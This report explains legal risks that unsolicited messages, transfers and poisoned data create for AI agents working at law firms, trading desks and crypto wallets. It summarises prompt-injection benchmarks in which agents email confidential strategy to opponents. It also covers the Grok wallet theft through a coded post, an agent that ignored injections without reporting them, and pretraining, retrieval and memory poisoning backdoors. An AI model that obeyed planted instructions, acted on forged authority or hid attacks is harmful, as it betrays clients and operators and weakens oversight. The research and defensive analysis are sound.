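Under Rule 4.4(b) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, on which most states base their rules for lawyers, a lawyer who receives a document and knows or reasonably should know that it was sent by mistake must promptly tell the sender. The rule doesn't require the lawyer to return or delete it, although other law may. In federal civil cases, a party told that it has received privileged material must promptly return, set aside or destroy it, and may not use it until the dispute over it is resolved.

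A lawyer who uses such papers can be disqualified from the case. In *Rico v. Mitsubishi* (2007), the California Supreme Court upheld the disqualification of lawyers who had made full use of an opponent's confidential notes. An AI agent that sorts a law firm's email could put the contents of misdirected papers into summaries and draft arguments within minutes, before any lawyer noticed the mistake. To set the material aside, the firm would then have to find everything the agent had derived from it.

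An opponent would find this difficult to exploit deliberately. Rule 4.4(b) covers only accidental sending, and a client who knowingly sends privileged papers to the other side generally gives up the privilege. The greater danger comes from someone else, such as a disgruntled employee who leaks the opponent's papers to get the recipient disqualified.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to ask an organisation whether it holds data about them and to obtain a copy. The regulation can apply to American companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU. The request needs no special form or legal wording, so one sentence in a customer-service chat can be enough. Even an organisation with no data about the person has to tell them so.

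The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, says in its guidelines that the month starts when a request arrives through one of the organisation's official channels, even if the organisation isn't aware of it. This is close to the UETA rule, and it means the organisation can't use the excuse that only its agent had read the message. The organisation needn't act on a request sent to a random address that it doesn't offer for such contact, as long as it provides a suitable channel.

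Organisations can refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but they have to prove that a request is. A German case, *Brillen Rottler*, tested this rule on a possibly hostile request. A man signed up for an optician's newsletter, asked for his data 13 days later and demanded compensation when the optician refused. In September 2025, an Advocate General advised the EU's Court of Justice that even a first request can be excessive if the person is acting abusively. That November, the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data.

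Generative AI makes such requests very easy to write, and an attacker could send thousands. But each request should come from a real person whose data the organisation might hold, and the organisation can ask for more information if it reasonably doubts who is asking.

### Takedown notices, large payments and inside information

A US copyright takedown notice is a demand that an online service remove material a user has posted. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act doesn't require the service to comply, but it protects services from damages for their users' infringements on condition that they remove the material "expeditiously" after a valid notice. A service that is confident a notice is wrong can ignore it and risk a lawsuit. A notice that lacks essential details, such as which work was infringed, doesn't count as evidence that the service knew of the infringement.

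Takedown notices pose little risk to the research firm's purchasing agent because it hosts nothing, but an agent that moderates a marketplace could do a lot of harm if it removed everything strangers complained about. In November 2023, Google sued two people in Vietnam, accusing them of sending fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, apparently to remove competitors from its search results. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes anyone who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement liable for the resulting losses. It also lets the user who posted the material object, and the service must then usually restore it within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues.

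Some laws don't allow time for careful checking. Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has given covered platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image shared without consent after the person shown makes a valid request.

Section 6050I of the US tax code requires anyone who receives more than $10,000 in cash in the course of business to report it within 15 days, with the payer's name, address and taxpayer number. In 2021, Congress expanded the definition of cash to include digital assets. A recipient who knows only the sender's blockchain address could not complete that report.

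In January 2024, the Internal Revenue Service announced that businesses do not have to count digital assets until the Treasury issues regulations. An operator should check whether the Treasury has issued them before relying on this suspension. Using section 6050I for an attack is expensive in any case, because the sender has to give the victim more than $10,000. The law may also not cover a gift from a stranger, since the gift is not obviously received in the course of business.

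A stranger can easily send inside information to a trading agent, for example by emailing it an unpublished earnings figure for a company whose shares it trades. The operator may then have to stop trading those shares until the company publishes its results, though it doesn't have to report anything. If the agent trades anyway, the operator may have to show that the email did not affect the trade.

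Insider-trading law is less strict in the US than in the EU. US law generally requires someone to have breached a duty by passing on or using the information. In *SEC v. Switzer* (1984), a court cleared a football coach who had traded on a conversation he overheard at a track meet, because the executive who was talking had not meant to tip him off. EU law applies to anyone who has inside information and knows, or ought to know, that it is inside information.

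A US rule protects companies whose traders were kept apart from the information. The company has to show that "the individual making the investment decision" was unaware of the information and that it had reasonable policies to prevent misuse. When an agent makes the decision, it is unclear who that individual is. The operator would be safer if it could prove that the email never reached the part of the system that trades.

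### A rule that discounts hostile contact

Lawyers have long faced a version of this problem. A lawyer who learns damaging secrets from someone looking for representation may be barred from acting against that person later, even if the person never becomes a client. This allows "taint shopping", in which one spouse in a divorce consults every good family lawyer in town so that the other spouse can't hire them.

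The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.18 sets out the duties lawyers owe to prospective clients. Under comment 2 to the rule, someone who contacts a lawyer "for the purpose of disqualifying the lawyer" is not a prospective client, so the lawyer does not owe them these duties.

OFAC's rules have no equivalent. OFAC was lenient after the Tornado Cash dusting, but recipients still had a duty to report, whereas comment 2 removes the duty altogether. A similar exception for dust would be harder to justify, because blocking is meant to keep property out of a sanctioned party's hands, and the sender's motives don't change whose property it is. But exempting dust from the reporting deadline and the penalties for missing it would do little harm to that aim.

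Any exception based on purpose requires proving the purpose, which can be difficult. It is fairly easy to identify a spouse who has seen eleven lawyers in a week, but not an anonymous sender of 12 cents.

Another provision in Comment 2 avoids this difficulty by relying on what the lawyer's website said, which lawyers can prove much more easily than what a stranger intended. If the website merely describes the practice and gives contact details, a stranger who sends in confidential information unprompted has not consulted the lawyer, whatever the stranger's motives. If the website invites people to describe their case, without clear warnings that limit the lawyer's obligations, a consultation has probably taken place. A law firm that puts an AI agent on its website to greet visitors and ask about their legal problems is inviting information, so it would need clear warnings at the start of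 the chat to keep that protection.

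## How can an unsolicited message lead an agent to break a rule itself?

A message can lead an agent to break a rule by including an instruction that the agent mistakes for one from its operator, or by giving false information that makes a prohibited action look like part of the agent's job. Researchers use the term indirect prompt injection mainly for planted instructions, but false information can work just as well.

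The stranger's refund request does harm only if the agent believes or obeys it, so a better model could make the request much less dangerous. But a better model couldn't prevent dusting, which doesn't depend on deceiving anyone.

### One stream of text

A language model receives all its input as a single sequence of text. For the research firm's agent, that sequence includes the operator's standing instructions, the current task, and whatever the agent has read in emails, web pages and invoices. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the operator's words more weight. The model learns to follow those marks during training, but nothing forces it to do so.

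An ordinary payment program takes the amount from the amount field of an invoice and ignores the notes. An agent also reads the notes, so it can respond when a supplier writes "we've moved, please use the new delivery address", but a sentence written by a stranger can also influence what it does next.

Wallet security doesn't help much once this happens, because the agent signs the payment with the correct key and the network accepts the transfer as valid. Mao and colleagues identify 12 routes by which a compromise can spread this way from one part of a system to another.

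### A simulated law firm

In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often such attacks work. They built simulated versions of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and tested agents on 14 kinds of work. In 1,998 of the tests, an innocent user gives the agent an ordinary task while an attacker tampers with something the agent will read or use.

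In the legal tests, the agent works at an invented law firm. It has 37 tools for tasks such as searching real case law, opening client files and preparing court filings, and it usually also has email or Slack. In one test, the agent must write a confidential memo on settling a patent case. The attacker has added a false document to the client's file and altered the descriptions of two of the agent's tools, so that a court appears to require sharing the memo with the other side. An agent running GPT-5.4 emailed the firm's entire strategy to the opposing lawyer. A real firm would have breached its duty of confidentiality under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.6.

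An attack counts as successful only if the harm occurs in the simulation. A program checks, for instance, whether the agent sent an email to an unauthorised recipient or put privileged information in a court filing. A separate check shows whether the agent also finished the user's original task.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the user was innocent. The name in brackets is the framework, the software that connects the model to its tools.

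| Agent | Legal | Finance | All 14 kinds of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (OpenClaw) | 76.6% | 54.8% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI Agents SDK) | 66.2% | 40.4% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI Agents SDK) | 58.1% | 35.9% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google ADK) | 56.3% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenClaw) | 40.7% | 15.5% | 17.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Claude Code) | 26.6% | 7.1% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Claude Code) | 9.5% | 0.6% | Not given |

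Most of these agents did worse in legal work than in finance. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the authority of a law firm's internal papers, since an agent has to rely on case notes and partners' memos to do its job and can't easily tell forgeries from real ones. Results also varied by type of harm. Opus 4.6 on Claude Code never put privileged information into a court filing, but it put prohibited socioeconomic or demographic factors into a sentencing memo in 35.3% of the relevant tests.

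These rates overstate what a stranger could do by email. The legal attacks assume that someone has tampered with the firm's own files or tools, which would normally take a break-in or an insider. Across the whole benchmark, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 22.2% of the time when they changed only its surroundings, such as emails and documents, and 83.3% of the time when they changed its "skills", the agent's stored instructions for particular jobs. An AI attacker had also refined the attacks against an older model, GPT-5.1, so the figures don't show how often a hastily written email would succeed. An attacker who refined the attacks against each agent separately would probably have done better, though.

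The finance categories don't include payments to sanctioned parties. The closest is payment fraud, in which the attacker diverts a legitimate payment to another account. This attack succeeded in 68.8% of tests with Gemini 3 Pro, 25% with GPT-5.4 on OpenAI's framework and none with Opus 4.6.

In the finance tests, attacks worked best when the harmful action differed from the requested one in a single detail. Across nine agents, attempts to inflate the size of a trade succeeded 40.7% of the time on average, compared with 3.2% for attempts to make the agent sell everything and send the money away. The research firm's agent pays invoices as part of its job, so an ordinary-looking invoice with a sanctioned party's address is probably more dangerous than the stranger's request for a refund.

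An agent can also refuse too late, because a prohibited payment is a violation as soon as it goes out. In finance tests where the user was the attacker, GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's framework resisted 97 attacks, but in about a quarter of those it placed trades, sent emails or took other harmful steps before it stopped.

Opus 4.6 had a different weakness. In 77% of the legal tests, it ignored the planted instruction and finished its task, as a user would want, but it usually did so without mentioning the instruction. The agent's operator may therefore never learn of the attack, and would lack evidence of it if they later had to explain themselves to OFAC.

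### Why filtering out commands isn't enough

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that outsiders could make an agent do the wrong thing even if it only ever followed instructions from its operator. They give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The danger lies in the claim of approval, which may be false.

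Their argument has five steps:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on its context. The context includes who is asking, who receives the result, whose interests are at stake, what kind of action it is and who authorised it.
2. An agent learns some of this context from material that outsiders can write, and it can't verify all of it before it has to act.
3. An outsider can therefore make a false claim that would justify a harmful action if it were true.
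4. If the false claim looks exactly like a true one, the agent has to respond to both in the same way.
5. An agent that accepts such claims will sometimes carry out an attack, and an agent that rejects them will sometimes refuse a legitimate request.

The five elements of context come from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. The false claim can be about something other than authority. For example, an email might say that an important client will leave unless the agent confirms a meeting today, which would be a good reason to confirm if it were true.

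Let *p* be the probability that the agent acts when it sees a particular set of evidence. The agent does harm with probability *p* if the claim is false, and wrongly refuses with probability 1 − *p* if the claim is true. These two error rates add up to 1, so changing *p* lowers one only by raising the other. To lower both, the agent needs further evidence that differs between the two cases.

The developer still has to choose *p*, and the best choice depends on the costs. Suppose one request in 1,000 is false, and wrongly refusing a genuine request costs $5. Refusing all 1,000 would cost $4,995, so accepting them makes sense only if a successful attack would cost less than that. But the proportion of false requests will rise if attackers discover that the agent accepts them.

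### How strong is the argument?

The third step has good experimental support. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 tasks that did not authorise it to send anything. An AI attacker then wrote emails meant to make it send a message anyway, revising them after each failure. The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for unrefined emails. Most of the successful emails gave the agent false evidence that its user had already agreed.

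The best of these emails also worked, without changes, on GPT-5.4 (63.3%) and Gemini 3 Pro (92.6%). An attacker could therefore practise on one model and use the same emails on another. But the attacker in this experiment had a copy of the assistant's confidential instructions and detailed feedback after every attempt, which few strangers would have.

Another of their experiments is less persuasive. The researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause, which in only one version claimed that the assistant had authority to reply. Two Meta detectors designed to spot injections scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance. But the detectors saw only the email, not the user's instructions, so they could not have known whether a reply was allowed.

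The false claim of authority also made little difference to the agent. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of those that didn't. It failed mainly by disregarding the limits of its task rather than by believing a lie. SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training to resist injections, did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively.

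The second and fourth steps are the weak points. The proof doesn't show that every task involves true and false claims that look identical. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this depends on what the agent can verify, which is presumably why the title includes "may".

For many risky actions, the agent doesn't need to rely on the message. The research firm could decide in advance that its agent never returns an unexpected deposit. A few honest senders would have to wait for a person to deal with them, but that is a minor inconvenience compared with making prohibited payments. The firm could also have ordinary software check whether an address is on the SDN List, so that no wording in an email can affect the result.

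Some of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's own results support this reply. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined a request the agent was authorised to carry out with one it was not. GPT-5.4 carried out the unauthorised request in 34% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Both figures fell to zero when the user added that messages to outsiders needed approval. Adding the same sentence reduced GPT-5.2's figure from 65% to 12%. No attacker was trying to get round the limit in these scenarios, so the limit might hold less well against a determined attacker.

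People face the same dilemma. An accounts clerk can't tell from an email about a supplier's new bank details whether it is genuine, so a careful clerk phones the supplier on a known number. The argument implies that no agent can reject every false claim without sometimes refusing a true one it can't check, but it doesn't follow that agents must be easier to fool than clerks.

Some cases under sanctions law are hard to verify. Two suppliers might send identical invoices and both pass screening, even though blocked persons own 55 percent of one supplier. Neither an agent nor a clerk could tell the suppliers apart without reliable ownership records. A firm that refused every supplier whose owners it couldn't identify would probably lose a lot of legitimate business.

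### Planted headlines

A false news story can mislead a trading agent even if it contains no instructions. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three models a position of 300 shares and asked each to buy, sell or hold. In half the cases, the models also saw an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time they saw the report, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole position.

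The researchers also replayed hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold every time they saw the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 2000. But Luna chose to hold in 318 of 324 decisions about two other hoaxes: a false tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013 and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023. In 307 of those 318 decisions, it wrote that the news needed confirmation.

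Gemini seemed cautious about the tweet largely because it recognised an old hoax, which is little protection against an attacker who writes a new one. When the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original had, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions and often identified the hoax. It sold in 96% when the researchers replaced his name with "the President".

Selling shares on false news is usually a costly mistake, and it is a violation only if it breaches a rule, such as a company policy of trading only on confirmed reports or a limit on daily losses. The models in this test had no such policy and couldn't look for a second source, so the results measure how readily they act on a headline, not how often they would disobey a rule against doing so.

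One headline can also reach many agents at once. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, the false report caused a crash in every run with 400 agents, because the agents all sold within a few minutes of one another.

### Papers from the other side

A law firm's agent often has to read what the firm's opponent sends, whereas a trading agent can ignore a news site. Wang and Saxena point out that the opposing party in a lawsuit writes the briefs that a research agent summarises and produces the documents that a review agent searches. The firm may have requested those documents, but it did not ask for any text in them aimed at its agent.

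Opponents can therefore lawfully put material into a firm's files, whereas Chen and colleagues' attackers had to tamper with them. But the firm knows which papers came from the other side. If its document system labels those papers by source and the agent takes the label into account, a supposed memo from one of the firm's partners should look very odd among them. If the system mixes everything together, the agent may have no way to tell where the memo came from.

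Wang and Saxena did not test legal agents, and they cite no case of a litigant hiding instructions in court papers. But authors have tried something similar in academic publishing. In July 2025, 18 online manuscripts contained hidden requests for AI reviewers to give favourable reviews.

Litigants risk more than an anonymous stranger does, because the court knows who they are and can punish them and their lawyers. They may still be strongly tempted in a large case, where the text could go unnoticed among thousands of pages. If it worked, the victim's agent might send privileged papers to the wrong person, and the lawyers responsible for the agent would be accountable for the breach of confidentiality.

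### Transfers that carry messages

An attacker doesn't need an inbox to reach an agent that manages a cryptocurrency wallet. A transfer can bring misleading information with it in several ways:

- **Token names.** Anyone can create a token, choose its name and send it to a stranger. When the agent checks its balances, it may read the name along with the amount.
- **Memo fields.** Some blockchains let the sender attach a short note. Exchanges use these notes to match deposits to customers, but a sender can usually write anything.
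- **Look-alike addresses.** A sender can use an address that closely resembles one the victim often pays. A tiny transfer puts it into the victim's payment history, where someone may later copy it by mistake. An agent that looks through its history for "the usual supplier" could make the same error.

A look-alike address can mislead an agent without any message. If the agent paid one that belonged to a sanctioned party, the operator would have made a prohibited payment even though nobody had told the agent to do anything unusual. Ordinary software that compares every character would catch the difference, but a language model copying a long string of letters and digits might miss it.

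Wang and Saxena list blockchain data among the inputs of cryptocurrency agents, but they did not test these channels, so it is not known how often messages sent through them would mislead agents. A single transfer from a sanctioned address could require the firm to file a report, and could also lead to a prohibited payment if the agent followed an attached note and sent money back.

An agent that ignores all unsolicited notes would be safe from a forged legal notice but would miss a genuine one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe this trade-off. The lawyers pursuing the Binance thieves, for example, attached notices of a real court order to tiny bitcoin transfers.

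### The theft from Grok's wallet

In May 2026, someone used messages on X to take tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000 from a wallet assigned to Grok, xAI's chatbot, without ever having the wallet's private key. The wallet came from Bankr, whose bot makes cryptocurrency transactions in response to posts. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the bot reported on 4 May that it had sent 3 billion DRB tokens, and the transfer appears on the blockchain.

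BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* says that the attacker began by giving Grok's wallet a Bankr membership token, which activated its full transfer powers. Until then the wallet had only a limited ability to make transfers, according to John in *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*. The attacker then posted a coded message for Grok to translate and pass on, and Bankr's bot carried out the resulting instruction.

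The loss is well documented, but the role of the gift is less certain. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* says only that the attacker "reportedly" sent the token, and the summary in OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) attributes the theft to the coded message. If the press accounts are right, the wallet's permissions depended on what it held, and any stranger could add to its contents.

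The coded message also hid who was giving the order. The order came from a stranger but reached Bankr's bot through the account that controlled the wallet, so a check on whether it came from the right account would have found nothing wrong. Grok did not need to understand that it was authorising a payment.

This was a theft, and none of these accounts links the recipient to sanctions. But the same method could have sent the tokens to a blocked person, and it would have been hard to say whose violation that was. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that it could be controlled only through Grok's X account. Enzer and colleagues expect authorities to ask who set an agent's permissions and who could have stopped the payment. In this case, those questions point more towards Bankr than xAI. About 80 percent of the money was later returned, but a refund would not have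 undone a sanctions violation.

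## How far is data poisoning a fair comparison?

Data poisoning is a fair comparison for how a stranger's material gets into a system, but a poor one for why it does harm. A poisoned document does harm only if it changes what a model says or does, whereas a few cents from a sanctioned sender create a legal duty even if no agent ever handles them. The two are most alike when the data is itself unlawful, as with some of the images that the dataset LAION-5B links to.

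Attackers have three places to plant poison: training data, document stores and agents' long-term memory.

### Training data

Many large image datasets are lists of web links with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old links. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two such datasets. In a private test, they replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's roughly 400 million images, which made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

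They found no evidence that anyone had used this trick in a real attack. After they warned the maintainers of ten datasets, six adopted integrity checks, which compare a digital fingerprint of each downloaded image with that of the original.

Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. Their trigger made the model write gibberish.

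The backdoor worked in models of every size tested with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. But the backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which is of little use to someone who wants an agent to break a rule. The study also didn't test whether the backdoor would remain after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

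Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed both points. They trained models on poisoned web text and then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. They counted a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts:

| Trigger | Planted share of training data | Success with the largest model |
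|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking file path | 0.1% | 92.7% |
| Rare string of symbols | 0.1% | 10.5% |
| Rare string of symbols | 0.0005% (2,500 documents) | 1.4% |

The backdoor can therefore survive clean training, but 250 documents is a poor estimate of how many a useful attack requires. At the same document length, 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and on how far it has been trained, so the number of documents needed may not be constant for every kind of poison.

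The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public web pages and found comments on 3.4% of them. Of the comments they planted in saved copies of such pages, 71.9% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on any given page succeeds. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in, which is feasible with automated posting.

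Graf and colleagues found that later clean training removed more of the poison's effect in larger models, while Hu and colleagues' attack worked better on larger models. The results differ possibly because Graf and colleagues planted a general preference for one company over another, which ordinary training might remove more easily than a response to a specific trigger.

### Document stores

Many agents search a document store before they answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Software converts the question and every stored text into lists of numbers, picks the texts whose numbers are closest to the question's, and passes them to the model. A planted text has to be similar enough to the question to be picked, and persuasive enough that the model bases its answer on it rather than on the genuine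 texts. The attacker doesn't need to see the rest of the store.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested an assistant that answers questions about UK building standards, where a wrong figure could mean an escape stair that is too narrow. The study planted five false passages for each of 150 questions, and the assistant gave the false figure without the correct one for 33 questions (22%). Even with one false passage per question, the software had found the planted text every time, so when an attack failed, it was because the model didn't adopt the false figure.

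The wrong answers sounded just as sure as the right ones. Accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points under attack, but the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3 points. He also planted forged notices of rule amendments, and the assistant repeated them in all 18 answers in that test, often alongside the correct figure.

Other studies report much higher success on general-knowledge questions. In *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), five planted passages per question changed 90 of 100 answers to the attacker's answer, and a single passage was enough in most cases. *InceptionRAG* (2026) reports success above 91% with the fewest planted passages tested. The strict scoring in He's study may explain part of the gap, and building standards may also state the correct figure more plainly than general sources do.

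Even a 22% success rate would be a serious problem for the hypothetical research firm, because its agent could make a prohibited payment if it relied on just one false note about a payee's screening.

### Long-term memory

Some assistants save notes about their users for later sessions. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested whether an outsider could plant a false note, such as that the user always wants files uploaded to a particular address. The user asks the assistant to read an ordinary document, to which the attacker has added text designed to make it save the note. The attack then has to succeed in three stages:

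1. **Storage.** The assistant saves the false note. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% of notes meant to change an agent's actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%.
2. **Retrieval.** The system finds the note in a later session. Across six models, it did so 94% to 98% of the time when the new task was related to the note, and 13% to 18% of the time when it wasn't.
3. **Use.** The agent acts on the note. In related tasks, it did so 60% to 89% of the time once the note had been retrieved.

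When the researchers measured all three stages together, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones.

The attacker needs only one document and doesn't need access to the memory. The same wrapper text also works with many different documents and false notes, though the researchers used AI models to refine it over repeated attempts. The researchers tried some attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and each assistant saved the false note in 24 of 25 cases. These figures overstate the general risk because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

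### How poisoning resembles dusting

Training sets, document stores and wallets all take in material from strangers, but dust is much more certain to arrive than poisoned data. A valid transfer always reaches the wallet, whereas by Graf and colleagues' figures more than 99.8% of attempts to plant a comment in training data would fail.

Both attacks can require few resources, even against a large target. Extra clean text did not protect the larger models that Souly and colleagues tested, just as a large balance doesn't protect a wallet under the any-contact taint rule. A percentage threshold does protect a large wallet, but their results suggest that developers can't get similar protection by adding clean data.

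The victims don't consent to the harmful material in either case, but a victim of poisoning has usually requested the content that contains it. A developer's crawler requests each page it collects, and the users in the memory study asked their assistants to read the document. The owner of a dusted wallet didn't request anything and only needed an address to receive the dust. An email attachment that an agent files automatically is therefore closer to dust than a web page in a training set is.

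Both problems can go undiscovered for months. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard ability tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean version, so a developer who relied on those tests would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor. Dust is visible on the ledger, so if it goes unnoticed, the most likely reason is that nobody checked.

Cleaning up can also be difficult. A developer who discovers poison in training data may have to retrain the model from scratch. Deleting a bad file or memory is easier, but its contents may survive elsewhere. He's assistant also used a graph of facts that software had extracted from the documents, so wording from a document could reach the model through the graph even after a filter had withheld the original text. The research firm can isolate dust quickly, but it can't delete it and has to report it every year.

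### Where the comparison breaks down

Poisoned data can do harm only if it influences the model. The attack fails if a filter removes the planted text or the text has no effect on the model, as it did when Souly and colleagues planted only 100 documents.

Unlike poisoned data, sanctioned money can create obligations for its recipient without influencing anything. A model that never believed a false document would make the research firm much safer from poisoning, but the firm would still have to freeze and report the sanctioned dust.

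Poisoning also differs from dusting in that it depends on staying hidden, because a developer who finds the planted text can remove it. An attacker who sends dust to cause a lockout needs the screening software to detect it, and Kraken believed its attackers were counting on this in August 2026. More sensitive detection generally helps against poisoning, apart from the false alarms, but it can make dusting more effective if the software responds by locking the account.

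The contrast is weaker if the duster wants the victim to miss a reporting deadline, because the duster then benefits if the victim overlooks the money at first.

### When the data itself is unlawful

LAION-5B was a free list of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the public web. LAION, a non-profit, compiled it from an existing web crawl, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, Thiel showed in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008.

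None of the accounts suggests that anyone planted the links to harm LAION. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says the images came from a wide range of sources, including mainstream social media. The researchers found the images mainly by comparing their digital fingerprints with databases of known abuse images, so they didn't have to view any. They reported the links to child-protection organisations in the US and Canada.

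LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) announced that data of this kind must be deleted immediately under the GDPR. It also urged everyone who used LAION-5B to delete their copies or remove the suspect links.

The clean-up took eight months. LAION (2024) compared the dataset with 16.2 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and found 2,236 matching links, many of them probably dead. It could do this without opening any links because it had fingerprinted its images in early 2023 to guard against the poisoning attack Carlini and colleagues described.

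The cleaned version left out about 65 million entries, because LAION also removed images that an automatic filter had rated as very likely unsafe and whose captions contained suspicious words. Removing so many entries also let people with old copies delete everything missing from the new version without learning which few links were illegal.

None of this changed the models that developers had already trained. Thiel's report recommended ways to alter those models. In Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, the child-safety non-profit Thorn suggests that developers and hosting sites remove models trained on such material.

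The images probably also did some harm by influencing models. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, they helped make it easier for some image generators to produce realistic abuse images. But LAION would have had to delete the links even if no model had learned from them. In that respect, the case is much closer to dusting than to ordinary poisoning.

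A later case at Amazon shows that the legal problem can arise even when the material never influences a model. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reports that in 2025 the company found hundreds of thousands of pieces of suspected abuse material in data it had gathered for AI training. Amazon removed the material before training, so it influenced no model, but still reported it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that collects such reports. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 all concerned known images.

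Amazon did not tell the center where the images had come from, which child-safety officials said could hinder the search for perpetrators. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes the company as saying it lacked the information to make its reports "actionable". By contrast, someone who receives dust from a sanctioned address can give OFAC that address.

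Someone could in principle plant unlawful images to get a dataset withdrawn, much as a duster tries to get an account locked. The whole LAION-5B dataset went offline even though the matching links made up only about 0.00004% of it. But the attacker would have to handle child abuse images, which is itself a serious crime.

The research firm's agent buys data, so it could acquire a dataset containing illegal images as well as receive sanctioned dust. The firm would have to treat the two very differently. LAION had to delete its links at once, but destroying blocked dust would probably be a violation. An agent that deleted everything it wasn't supposed to have could therefore put the firm in breach of sanctions law.

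## How should an agent handle transfers and notices it did not ask for?

An agent should hold back only the suspect amount, pass a record of it to a person, and keep working with the rest of its money. Suppose a US distributor's purchasing agent holds 20 ether, worth $50,000 at the price assumed earlier. An address on the SDN List then sends it 0.00002 ether, worth five cents. The distributor could have given the agent any of three standing policies:

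| Policy | What the agent can spend afterwards | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze everything | Nothing until a person has reviewed the deposit | Anyone with sanctioned funds can stop the agent |
| Ignore the deposit | $50,000.05 | A missed report, and a prohibited payment if the agent spends the five cents |
| Hold only the suspect amount | $50,000 | The hold may fail, or nobody may file the report |

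Freezing everything keeps the agent from spending blocked property, but it also lets strangers stop the agent from working. If a review takes two days and someone sends another five cents every two days, the agent never works again. A year of this would cost the attacker about $9 plus network fees. A full freeze still makes sense when there are other warning signs, for instance if the agent has already paid the sender. The operator then needs to find out whether someone has tampered with the agent before it pays anyone else.

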